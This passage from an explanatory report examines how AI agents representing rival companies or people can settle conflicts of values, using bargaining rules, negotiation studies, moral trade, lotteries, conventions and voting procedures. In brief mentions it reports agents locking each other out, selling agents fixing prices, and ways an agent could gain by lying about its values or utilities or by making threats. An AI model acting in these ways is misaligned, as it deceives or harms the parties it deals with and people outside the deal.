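| Requested by group 2 | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Offered by group 1 | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Never offered | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |

Group 2 voted against the offer, and group 1 got 41 points when it could have had 57. The utilitarian rule would have endorsed the offer because it had the largest total, even though group 2 would have lost nine points. The Nash and egalitarian rules would both have picked group 2's request.

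This happened repeatedly with Qwen3-Next-80B. In all 60 games of the final experiment, the representative who stood to lose asked for a plan that benefited everyone, but only six games ended in such a deal. When the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, 31 games did. A proposer choosing at random would have offered such a plan about as often. In both cases, the voters passed every offer that helped everyone, 37 in total, and the group that would have lost points vetoed each of the other 83.

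Majority rule would not have solved the problem. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, majorities passed 15 of 24 offers in games with a conflict, and all 15 left somebody with fewer points. When unanimity was required, only two offers passed, and both helped everyone. Each group could veto a bad deal, but the veto could not get a good one proposed.

### Training agents to reach agreement

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a model to resolve conflicts of values. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that always wants the cheapest option and one that wants to invest heavily in quality. It also wrote 1,100 dilemmas, from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to how to handle a colleague who takes credit for others' ideas.

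For each dilemma, Qwen3-14B took one persona and a frozen copy of it took the other. They had up to seven turns to agree. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had settled on a single concrete plan. If they had, Qwen3-14B wrote up the plan and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5 on how far it expanded everyone's "agency", meaning their knowledge, power, vitality and concern for others. Negotiations that ended without agreement scored 0. Qwen3-14B negotiated each dilemma eight times, and training made it more likely to talk as it had in the attempts that scored above average.

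During training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's 63% of the time, excluding cases where its verdict depended on the order of the answers. It preferred solutions from a version trained for the same goal without negotiation to the original's only 42% of the time. Practice at negotiating therefore seems to have helped, though the researchers did not test whether the dilemmas and personas alone would have helped as much.

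The agreement judge can miss a bad compromise. It reads the latest exchange but not the personas, so it can't check whether the plan serves either one. It is told to reject a grudging surrender, but an agent that gives in without showing reluctance will pass. Since failing to agree always scored 0, the model had an incentive to give in. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise, and they did not have people evaluate the results.

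Agents can also agree on a plan that avoids their conflict instead of resolving it. In one test, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily, which, according to its answer, would ensure that the prisoner was cleared. GPT-5.2 judged this better than the original model's answer. But if the client refuses, the therapist must still choose between keeping the confession confidential and helping the prisoner.

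The scores are also uncertain. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the negotiations, it gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini only 28% of the time, and the correlation between their scores was 0.24. On average, GPT-5.2 still gave higher scores to the plans that GPT-4o-mini had rated more highly.

### Negotiating without revealing objectives

Both personas in that experiment had instructions to look for a solution that also served the other. Agents for separate companies may want to hide their priorities, since a rival could exploit that information. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case on a simulated power grid with two agents running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A cost agent wanted to run the diesel generators and discharge the batteries while grid power was expensive. A resilience agent wanted to save the fuel and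 charge the batteries. The agents exchanged proposed settings and gave reasons for them, but neither revealed the formula it was trying to optimise.

The agents settled their differences in three ways, with 20 trials of each. They negotiated directly, worked through a mediator agent, or submitted proposals to a program that took a weighted average. The program gave more weight to agents that compromised. An agent that had halved its distance from the previous average, compared with its first proposal, counted twice as much as one that had not moved closer. The average results were as follows, where 1 is the best outcome an agent could get and 0 the worst:

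| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Weighted average | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat splitting the difference, so the agents found some joint gains without revealing their formulas. These gains probably came from differences in the agents' priorities. In the trials the researchers describe in detail, the cost agent gave up diesel power more readily than battery power.

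Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure made the results more consistent and fairer but less efficient. They measured fairness by how equally the two agents did in each trial. But on the table's averages, direct negotiation was best for the worse-off agent, and also best on the sum and product of the two agents' results. A group that judges by equality and a group that judges by the worst-off member could therefore choose different methods from the same data.

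Private objectives also make it hard to tell a firm limit from a bluff. In one trial with the weighted average, the resilience agent refused to let the batteries discharge, and the program had to impose its last average after ten rounds. The weighting could reward bluffing, because an agent that opened with an extreme demand would have more room to "compromise". These agents had instructions to open with their true preferences, but a rival company's agent might have no such instructions.

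### Trading one issue for another

The diesel and battery settings were two issues, and bargaining over both at once can help. Suppose agents 1 and 3 have to settle the release date and which company will handle customer support. Each divides 10 points between the issues according to how much it cares about getting its way:

| | Release date | Customer support |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 3 | 7 |

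If agents 1 and 3 settle each issue by a coin toss, each can expect 5 points. If agent 1 gets its date and agent 3 gets its way on support, they get 8 and 7 points. Neither has changed its mind about either issue, and nobody has to compare one agent's points with the other's. The trade works because the agents care most about different issues. If both put 8 points on the date, whoever gave it up would be left with 2.

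The same logic applies to moral views. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul agrees to become vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better.

Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights campaign and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control campaign. Since the donations would roughly cancel out, both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other, each expects the two donations to have the same net effect as $500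 for their own side. Each should still accept if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* expects advanced AI to make such trades easier by finding more of them and enforcing the contracts. It also points out that people with similar concerns may have less to trade. Two believers who worship different gods both care most about worship, so each may gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than with the other believer.

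Moral trades need two kinds of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat, which she could check or secure with a deposit that he would forfeit for cheating. She also has to trust that he would not have stopped anyway, and no contract can guarantee that. Ord suggests that this second problem is smallest in short deals between people who know each other's character. Two agents that meet once have neither advantage. Even an honest trade can make things worse by the standards of people who took no part in it.

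### Threats and false claims

If an agreement depends on what would happen without one, an agent can gain by changing that default. Suppose agent 1, in the game with A and B, can credibly threaten to leave agent 2 with −1 if they fail to agree. The Nash product becomes (2 + 2q)(3 − q), which is largest when q is 100%. Without having to carry out the threat, agent 1 goes from a fair coin flip to getting its preferred option for certain.

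Threats can be especially harmful when values differ. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, but she threatens to mistreat them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Forethought warns that even a small risk of such threats being carried out could offset much of the benefit of trade. It also doubts whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

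A group can weaken the incentive by fixing the default before bargaining starts and preventing its members from making it worse. The release agents already have a fixed default, because the old version stays in place if they miss Friday's deadline. The coding agents in Anthropic's experiment had no fixed default, because each could lock the others out.

Paying for good behaviour creates a milder version of the problem. Ord notes that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat, hoping that others will pay him to stop.

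Agents can also lie about their values or principles. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents could make commitments to one another based on shared values, but leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to be principled. Agents have a strong incentive to lie when their partners are flexible. An agent that says its company accepts only equal splits may get one even if the claim is false.

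An agent can also gain by lying about its utilities. The Nash rule picks "now" when the release agents report their true utilities. If agent 3 reports 3 instead of 6 for "now" and 1 instead of 3 for "limited", the products become 96 for "now", 45 for "limited" and 126 for "tested", so the rule picks "tested". That is agent 3's favourite plan, worth 9 to it compared with 6 for "now", and the plan agent 1 likes least. No test could expose the lie, so the others would be safer with a procedure that doesn't require these numbers.

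## When can agents act without agreeing on values?

Agents can use several procedures without reporting how much they value each outcome or agreeing on a principle of fairness. Each procedure depends on a condition and fails in its own way when that condition doesn't hold.

### The same action for different reasons

Suppose someone proposes that the companies back up all customer accounts before any upgrade. Agent 1 supports the rule because company 1 can release sooner if it can recover quickly from a failure. Agent 2 wants to protect customers' data, and agent 3 wants fewer calls to the help desk. The agents can adopt the rule without discussing which reason matters most.

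Parties can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he uses the idea to explain how judges with opposed values can run one legal system. They agree on who wins a case and on a narrow reason for the result, and leave out their deeper theories. Similarly, people may want to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, value stable ecosystems, or think an obscure species might yield a medicine.

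*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein 1995) advises staying at the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case, and says that parties who disagree on an abstraction can move to something more particular. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer, a US Supreme Court justice, who said the federal Sentencing Commission had to rely on past practice instead of working out a theory, because good arguments pointed in opposite directions. Breyer suggested asking friends to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserve, and predicted that their lists would not match.

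This route requires everyone's reasons to support the same action. Agents can spoil the agreement by trying to agree on the reasons too. If the group must record why it adopted the backup rule, each agent has a motive to get its own reason recorded, since that reason could guide later decisions. Sunstein notes that voting cycles and strategic behaviour may arise when judges each want their own rationale to become law.

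### Overlapping consensus and truce

The philosopher John Rawls describes a more ambitious kind of agreement in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), in which citizens with opposing religions and moral philosophies support the same principles of justice for their political institutions. In his main example, some citizens support basic liberties because their faith teaches toleration, and others because they hold a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. A third group has no wider theory but thinks that the political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

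Sunstein says he is most interested in people who disagree on general principles but can agree on individual cases, while Rawls is more interested in people who disagree on particulars but can agree on abstractions.

Rawls distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side keeps only while it benefits. Two hostile states may honour a treaty because neither would gain by breaking it, and either may break it once it would gain. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants each held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Toleration between them could only be a truce, because whichever side became dominant would have ended it. Rawls's test is whether each side would keep supporting the agreement if it became the stronger one.

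Suppose the companies agree that no agent will change the shared program without warning the others. The test is whether agent 1 would still give warnings if company 1 gained sole control of the release channel. It would stop if it gave them only because the others could retaliate, but continue if it thinks the other companies' customers are owed a warning. Some of the Mythos 5 agents in Anthropic's experiment did something similar when they reversed a lockout that had already succeeded. Agents in a truce have no reason to give up such an advantage, but a single episode can't show whether the Mythos 5 agents would do it again.

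### When a new case comes up

One objection to such agreements is that they hold only for the cases the parties had in mind. Suppose the companies discover a security hole they should close today, but a full backup takes two days. Agent 1 supported backups for speed, so it would skip this one. Agent 3 supported them to avoid losing accounts, so it would wait. Agent 2 supported them to protect customers' data, which is at risk either way. The agents can't decide what to do from the rule alone, and they never agreed on its purpose.

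Sunstein could reply that courts meet new cases all the time. Judges compare a new case with settled ones and turn to a more abstract principle only if the comparison isn't enough. Insisting on a complete theory from the start would not help, because the parties don't share one, and it would prevent the agreements they can reach. Rawls adds that agreeing on principles is worthless unless the parties also agree on how to apply them and assess evidence. The companies could follow this advice by deciding in advance who rules on cases nobody foresaw.

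The reply is stronger for courts than for agents. A court hears one dispute at a time, and the losing side has a strong reason to point out that its case is different. A software agent might apply the backup rule a thousand times before anyone notices that circumstances have changed.

Vague agreements make this worse. Legislators sometimes create a regulator by agreeing only that its rules must be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety". Sunstein points out that this leaves much of the important work to people outside the agreement. If the three companies tell their agents to release when the program is "reasonably safe", the agents will make the decision the companies thought they had made.

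### A text that everyone accepts

Agents can produce vague agreements quickly. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents drafted policies on behalf of people who disagree. In the first experiment, language models played the people. Each agent interviewed the person it represented and then joined a group discussion about how to govern swarms of AI agents. A separate agent redrafted the policy after every round.

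All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents had already agreed, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the results. The researchers wanted to study persistent disagreement, so they replaced the open-ended text with a budget that the agents had to divide in full among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. More money for one priority now meant less for another, and the outcomes varied more.

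The quick agreement may partly reflect how agreeable language models are, since they played both the agents and the people. The wording also mattered, because one text can endorse all four priorities without ranking them. A group that suspects its members agree only on the wording can run the same check by asking each agent what the text requires when two of its aims conflict.

The budget experiment also showed that an agent's influence can depend on things unrelated to whether its person's priorities are sound, such as how it argues. Across 5,947 discussions, Anthis and colleagues compared the group's budget with the one each simulated person wanted. If a person wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group adopts four equal shares, 20 percent of the funding goes where the person didn't want it, so the similarity is 80 out of 100. People got closer to the budget they wanted if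 they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence.

In another experiment, 746 human participants each tried three methods. They rated joining a discussion with AI agents at 7.6 out of 10, sending an agent to speak for them at 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI at 6.1. Most felt that their agent had represented them accurately, though one wrote that the agent had been "steamrolled". The ratings measure satisfaction with the process, not whether the participants came to agree.

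Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed an incompletely theorised agreement for AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They hoped that researchers who worry about AI's near-term harms and those who worry about its long-term risks could cooperate on selected policies that both find useful, while keeping their different outlooks. This is sensible for a measure such as requiring companies to report accidents, which both camps can support for their own reasons. It is less helpful when the camps compete for the same grant money, and the experiments by Anthis and colleagues suggest that the disagreement would reappear there.

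### Improvements on the default

Agents can act together without common reasons if each of them gains. Suppose a fault in the old version of the program makes it crash for customers of all three companies. The agents can repair the fault today and decide the release date later. Each agent only has to judge whether the repair would make its own company better off.

This works as long as some Pareto improvement on the default exists. If there are several and each agent prefers a different one, the group has a bargaining problem. If there are none, the group is left with the default, which favours any member who prefers it. For example, if company 3's customers were happy with the old version, agent 3 could block every release plan by withholding its consent.

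A change that benefits every agent in the group can also harm people outside it, as when Anthropic's selling agents fixed their prices. A group that relies on such changes therefore has to count everyone they affect, including people with no agent present.

### Separate areas

A group can avoid many collective choices by letting each member decide alone within its own area. For example, each company could write its own help pages. The companies could also build three release channels, so that company 1's customers get the new version now and company 3's get it after testing. That would cost money, but the companies would no longer need to agree on a single release date.

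Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, extend this idea by letting a population split into groups, each with its own agreement. Every agent starts with a list of how much weight it gives to each value and how it judges the options by those values, along with a limit on how far it will move from that list. Agents link to others whose lists are close enough to their own. Each agent then repeatedly adjusts its list towards its neighbours' lists, while being pulled back towards its original one. A link breaks if two agents differ by more than either will accept. Eventually, every connected group settles on one list.

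A test of this used survey data from 876 people who had judged six energy policies for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The strictest limits split them into 45 groups, many with only one member. Looser limits produced eight groups, then three, and the loosest produced a single agreement. Among the eight groups, one ranked making the area a sustainable energy provider for the whole country first, and another ranked it last.

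People ended up closer to their original values when there were more groups. That is almost inevitable, since splitting 876 people into 876 groups would let everyone keep their own values. The researchers set the limits themselves, so the results don't show how far the residents would have moved. The municipality may still need one energy policy, and different policies for different areas would help only if people with similar views live near each other.

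Separate areas work best when each agent cares little about what happens in the others' areas. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen showed what can go wrong otherwise. Two people, A and B, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sexual content. A disapproves of the book and B enjoys it. One of them can read it, or neither:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
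|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody reads it | A reads it | B reads it |
| B | A reads it | B reads it | Nobody reads it |

A would rather read the book than expose B to it, while B would most like to see A's prudish attitudes challenged. If each person decides what they themselves read, A chooses "nobody reads it" over "A reads it", and B chooses "B reads it" over "nobody reads it". B therefore ends up reading the book, although both would prefer that A read it instead.

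Every option now loses to another. "A reads it" loses to "nobody reads it" because A has the right to decide between them, "nobody reads it" loses to "B reads it" because B has the right to decide between those, and "B reads it" loses to "A reads it" because everyone prefers that A read it. Sen proved that any rule will sometimes leave the group with no best option if it must work for all possible preferences, gives at least two people the final say over one pair of options each, and follows every unanimous preference.

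Agents could run into the same conflict over a monitoring program that can run on company 1's server, company 3's server or neither. Agent 1 would prefer that the program not run at all, but would rather run it on company 1's server, where agent 1 can limit its reach, than have it run on company 3's. Agent 3 thinks company 1 needs the program most, so it would prefer to have it run there, but would rather run it on company 3's server than not at all. If each agent decides about its own company's server, agent 1 refuses the program and agent 3 runs it, although both would prefer to have it on company 1's server.

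Agents 1 and 3 could make a deal in which agent 1 runs the program and agent 3 promises not to. But agent 1 would rather switch the program off afterwards, so the deal needs enforcement. The group could instead accept that respecting each company's area sometimes means giving up something everyone wants. That may be reasonable, since agent 3's wish to see company 1 monitored is a poor reason to give agent 3 a say over company 1's server.

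### Lotteries and turns

If the companies need one decision and can't separate their areas, they can take turns or choose at random. Both methods treat the parties equally without comparing how much each cares. Over three quarterly releases, each company could choose the plan once. If their utilities stayed the same from one release to the next, each agent would get the same total utility as it could expect from three random draws, without the risk of losing all three.

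Each party has to find every possible result tolerable, because it may have to live with any of them. A company that considers an immediate release illegal won't accept a one-in-three chance of it. Turn-taking also requires similar stakes each time. If company 1's turn falls on a minor update and company 2's on the largest release in years, their turns are not equal. A company that has had its turn may also leave before the next one.

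The parties must also trust the draw. Each agent can secretly pick 0, 1 or 2 and publish a scrambled version of the number that it can't change later. Once all have done so, they reveal their numbers, add them up and divide by three. The remainder determines the plan. If they picked 2, 0 and 2, the sum is 4 and the remainder is 1. As long as one agent picks at random, the others can't steer the result. However, the last agent to reveal its number can work out the result first and refuse to continue if it would lose, so the companies need to agree beforehand on what happens then.

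### Steps that the group can undo

Agents who can't agree on a final plan may agree on a step that leaves all the plans open. For example, they could install the new code with its new features switched off. Customers would see no change, and company 3's help desk would not have to support two versions. The companies could later switch the features on in minutes if they chose "now", or leave them off for a month if they chose "tested".

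The group must be able to undo the step easily, and the delay must not do much harm. Agents can misjudge either condition. Once the new code has converted customers' accounts to a new format, reversing the change may be as risky as continuing. A trial can also become permanent without anyone deciding to keep it, because customers have come to depend on it.

Postponing the decision also favours some plans over others. If the agents keep delaying by a week to keep their options open, after four weeks they will have waited the month that agent 3 wanted. An agent that favours delay can therefore get its way by agreeing to one small, reversible step after another. Setting an expiry date helps, provided that the companies also settle which plan takes effect then.

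### Conventions

In some disputes, everyone needs to follow the same rule, but it makes little difference which one. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, and agents that share a program need to write dates the same way. A convention works when each agent would rather match the others than get its own preferred version.

Agents can sometimes reach the same answer without communicating. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) tested this with simulated robots on a grid. Each map had two to six robots and the same number of destinations, and the aim was for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. When robots competed for the same destination, each one asked its own copy of a language model which of them should have it. Each copy was told all the distances and that the other copies were identical models, but the copies could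 not communicate. If their answers differed, they tried once more, and if they still disagreed, a random draw decided.

In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from destination G and 5 from H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If robot 1 takes G, robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H, but if robot 2 takes G, both robots arrive within 5 steps. Both models named robot 2 as the one to take G.

Across seven models and 8,511 conflicts, the results were as follows. The last two columns compare the models' choices with a fixed rule that always favours the robot with the lowest number:

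| Model | Agreed on the first try | Needed a random draw | Average steps, fixed rule | Average steps, models' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 0.3% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 0.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 0.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 0.6% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 9.3% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
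| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 16.3% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

Most conflicts involved two robots, which would agree half the time if they answered at random. The Gemma models came close to the best possible average of 13.17 steps. The fixed rule never produces a disagreement, but the models had an advantage because they usually agreed on a better answer.

These robots had no conflict of values, because they all received the same score. If each were scored only on its own journey, both robot 1 and robot 2 would name themselves and clash, because getting G would save robot 1 two steps and robot 2 four steps. The study shows that copies of one model can coordinate when they share a goal, but this result does not carry over to agents that serve rival companies. Rival agents may still do well with the fixed rule, because they can adopt it before they know whom it will favour.

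Even when any rule would do, the group may settle on one its members did not favour. Flint et al. (*PNAS*, 2026) studied this in a "naming game", in which two agents at a time each picked one of two words, scoring points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their own recent meetings, and according to NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, nobody told them they belonged to a larger population. The researchers mostly simulated the agents, using the probabilities with which real models chose each word after each possible history.

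The groups did not always settle on the word their members initially preferred. A single Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", agents' initial preferences were nearly the same across all four models, yet groups running on two of the models converged on "her" and the rest on "his". This is probably because agents respond differently after a few meetings than they do at first. If they give up one word more easily, the other can spread even though fewer agents chose it at first.

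Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word, but that threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words. De Marzo and colleagues found a related pattern in conformity experiments, where agents in groups of up to 500 followed the majority at least as strongly as agents in small groups did, while their own leanings tended to influence their choices less.

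Nobody in the naming game lost anything when the less popular word won, because both words scored the same. Which convention wins matters more when it has lasting effects. If a thousand agents all start using one company's file format without deciding to, that company gains an advantage nobody chose to give it, and switching later would be hard. A convention is therefore poor evidence that its users wanted it. A group that cares about the outcome can vote before a convention forms.

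### Norms instead of shared values

Some researchers think arrangements like these should be the main way to make AI safe, not a fallback for when agreement fails. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational agents with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They compare it to the parallel axiom in geometry, which can be accepted or replaced to give a consistent theory either way. They would rather ask how people can live together than how to align AI with human values.

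Their answer is that conventions, norms and institutions hold societies together. Members of opposing parties in a legislature can pass laws because they follow its rules, without wanting the same things. Leibo and colleagues derive four design principles for AI systems:

- **Context:** a system should know enough about its situation to tell what is appropriate there. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from a technical support assistant.
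- **Local control:** communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- **Adaptation:** systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
- **Many centres of authority:** users, developers, platforms and regulators should share decisions, each with a defined role.

They also warn that searching for the one correct set of values can become coercive, because it means treating everyone who disagrees as mistaken. Even a goal that sounds universal, such as preventing human extinction, leads to disputes about values once people decide what it requires and who should bear the burden.

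People who think agents must agree on values also have a serious case. Leibo and colleagues trace one version to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which would direct AI towards what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. On this view, people disagree partly because they are mistaken, and an AI that only follows local norms would inherit their mistakes. Norms also work best in familiar situations, whereas agents that share a purpose can work out what to do in a new one. In the security hole example, three agents with the same purpose would know whether to skip the backup.

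Rawls's test raises a further doubt about relying on norms. Leibo and colleagues accept that people may obey norms out of self-interest, habit or fear of punishment, as well as because they see them as legitimate. Rawls would call an arrangement that rests only on interests a truce, which may end when one side becomes strong enough to ignore it. That could happen quickly among AI agents, since a company can replace its agent with a far more capable one overnight. Leibo and colleagues respond that society should prevent any person, system or alliance from gaining that much power. If this succeeds, norms can work without shared values, but otherwise the weaker parties depend on what the strongest one cares about.

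Leibo and colleagues also understate the difference between fact and opinion. They argue that what counts as good evidence depends on a community's norms, though they accept that better information can resolve some disagreements. The three companies can all count how many copied accounts break, whatever their cultures. If the companies treated that question as a permanent difference, they would miss their best chance of settling part of the dispute.

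The two sides disagree less about what a small group of agents needs. The companies' agents have to keep a few commitments, such as not disabling one another and honouring the result of a draw, even when they would gain by breaking them. Those commitments are values of a limited kind, and the companies can share them without agreeing on how bad a month's delay is. An agent that lacks them will follow the backup rule, the turns or the lottery only as long as someone else can force it to.

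## Who chooses the procedure, and when is the choice not the agents' to make?

Agents that would honour the result of a vote still have to agree on how to count it, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose nine agents rank plans A, B and C as follows:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

If each agent votes for one plan, A wins with four votes. In a runoff, B drops out, its two supporters switch to C, and C beats A by five to four. The Borda count gives B 11 points and the other plans 8 each. B also wins every two-way majority vote, by five to four against A and six to three against C. Each plan wins under some ordinary rule, even though every agent votes sincerely and there is no majority cycle.

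An agent that can do this arithmetic will argue for a rule as it would for a plan. The four supporters of A might favor plurality voting because it is simple, and the two supporters of B might favor the Borda count because it uses the whole ranking. Both arguments are reasonable, but the other agents have reason to be suspicious, just as they would if an agent proposed the measure for a contest it expected to win.

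### Voting on how to vote

The agents could vote on which rule to use. *Self-selective social choice functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2008) points out that if everyone's preferences over options are known, they turn into preferences over rules. Here, four agents want plurality most and the runoff least, because plurality gives them A and the runoff gives them C. The others rank the rules by the same reasoning, so the nine rankings of rules match the nine rankings of plans. Plurality, the runoff and the Borda count would therefore each pick itself in a vote on the three rules. A further vote on how to hold that vote would repeat the pattern.

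The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described this regress in 1962. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2000), Barbera and Jackson credit them with raising the problem first, but say they avoided it by concentrating on unanimous consent.

Neither plurality nor the Borda count always chooses itself over its rivals, a property that might seem to end the regress. If the nine agents choose only between these two rules, five of them prefer the Borda count because it gives them B instead of A, so a plurality vote selects the Borda count. The Borda count would also choose itself in this group, but it doesn't in every group. Suppose three agents rank the plans A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The Borda count picks B, by 7 points to A's 6. But if these agents use the Borda count to choose between the two rules, plurality wins, because three of the five prefer it for giving them A.

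Koray (2000), in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems*, proved that this failure is general. Among rules that treat all options alike and pick any option that everyone ranks first, only a dictatorship chooses itself in every case.

### Rules that survive their own vote

Barbera and Jackson set a weaker condition. They study yes-or-no decisions in which a change needs a fixed number of votes, and call a rule self-stable if no alternative has enough support to replace it under the existing rule's threshold. A self-stable rule doesn't have to be anyone's favourite. Until 2000, California had an unstable arrangement in which school bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot initiative could change that requirement with a simple majority. An initiative to lower the threshold to 55% passed with 53.4%, less than a school bond would need even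 under the new rule.

In Barbera and Jackson's model, voters choose the threshold when each knows only its own probability of favouring a change. Once voters know their positions, a vote on the rule can't alter the outcome. Suppose five agents need four votes to change anything, including the rule. If four want a change, they have no reason to alter the rule. If only three want it, they would like to lower the threshold to three, but that also takes four votes.

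If all voters are equally likely to want change, simple majority is self-stable, and for an odd number of voters it is the only self-stable rule. This holds even if each voter has only a 1% chance of wanting change. However the voters split, each is more likely to be in the larger group, so each wants the larger group to win.

Voters who differ in how likely they are to want change may have no stable voting rule. In Barbera and Jackson's example, three voters each have a 50% chance of wanting change, a fourth has a 37.5% chance and a fifth has an 18.75% chance. The first three prefer a threshold of two votes, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. The current threshold also applies to votes on changing it. Everyone opposes a threshold of one or five. At four, the first four voters can lower it to three; at three, the first three can lower it to two; and at two, the last two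 can raise it to three again.

The remedy is a separate, stricter rule for changing the rules. Using simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for amendments is always self-stable, because at least one voter would not gain from a higher voting threshold for ordinary decisions and at least one would not gain from a lower one. Majority rule with a two-thirds requirement for amendments is not always self-stable.

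Stability alone doesn't make a constitution good. Barbera and Jackson say they aren't ranking constitutions by quality, and a unanimity requirement lets one company that profits from a rule keep it in place. Their model also covers only choices between two options, so it doesn't apply to the nine agents' choice among three plans.

### Choosing before anyone knows who will win

The three software companies could still borrow the idea of choosing early. If they pick a voting rule today for next year's releases, no agent can work out which rule favours it in a dispute that hasn't arisen. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for agents that run buildings, defines constitutional choice as choosing rules without knowing the future. It proposes making the basic rules harder to amend than ordinary ones, such as tariffs and comfort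 settings, and having a system separate from the agents enforce them.

The companies must really not know which side they will be on in later decisions. If company 3 expects to be the cautious one in every release, it already knows that it wants a high threshold for change. It helps if the procedure covers several kinds of decision, because a company that is cautious about releases may be impatient about support costs.

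Agents that write their own rules may write weak ones. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared groups that voted on their rules with groups that received a fixed constitution. In one setting, six agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, played a public goods game. Each round, every agent received 10 tokens and decided how many to put in a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool and split it equally among all agents, including those who gave nothing. Agents could also pay to punish one another. Every ten rounds, the poorest agent was eliminated.

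In the self-governing groups, each agent could propose up to two amendments every ten rounds, and a majority decided. The fixed constitution came from an automated search that tried out many sets of rules beforehand. It told agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to punish anyone who didn't. The table gives a score that combines productivity, survival and harm, with a maximum of about 0.60:

| Value of each token after the pool is multiplied | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Fixed constitution |
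|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search had optimised the constitution for the first row. In the last row, every contribution destroys value, but the constitution still required agents to contribute everything and punish those who held back. Self-governing agents could see the new multiplier and adapt.

The self-governing agents never proposed costly punishment in 30 runs across three settings. They passed measures that depended on voluntary compliance, such as a minimum contribution of 7 tokens or a 5% penalty for giving too little. Niranjani and colleagues think groups are reluctant to pass sanctions against their own members. They suggest starting with a tested constitution and letting the agents amend it. That seems sensible for agents with a common interest, but rival companies would still have to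 agree on how hard the constitution should be to amend.

### An outside judge

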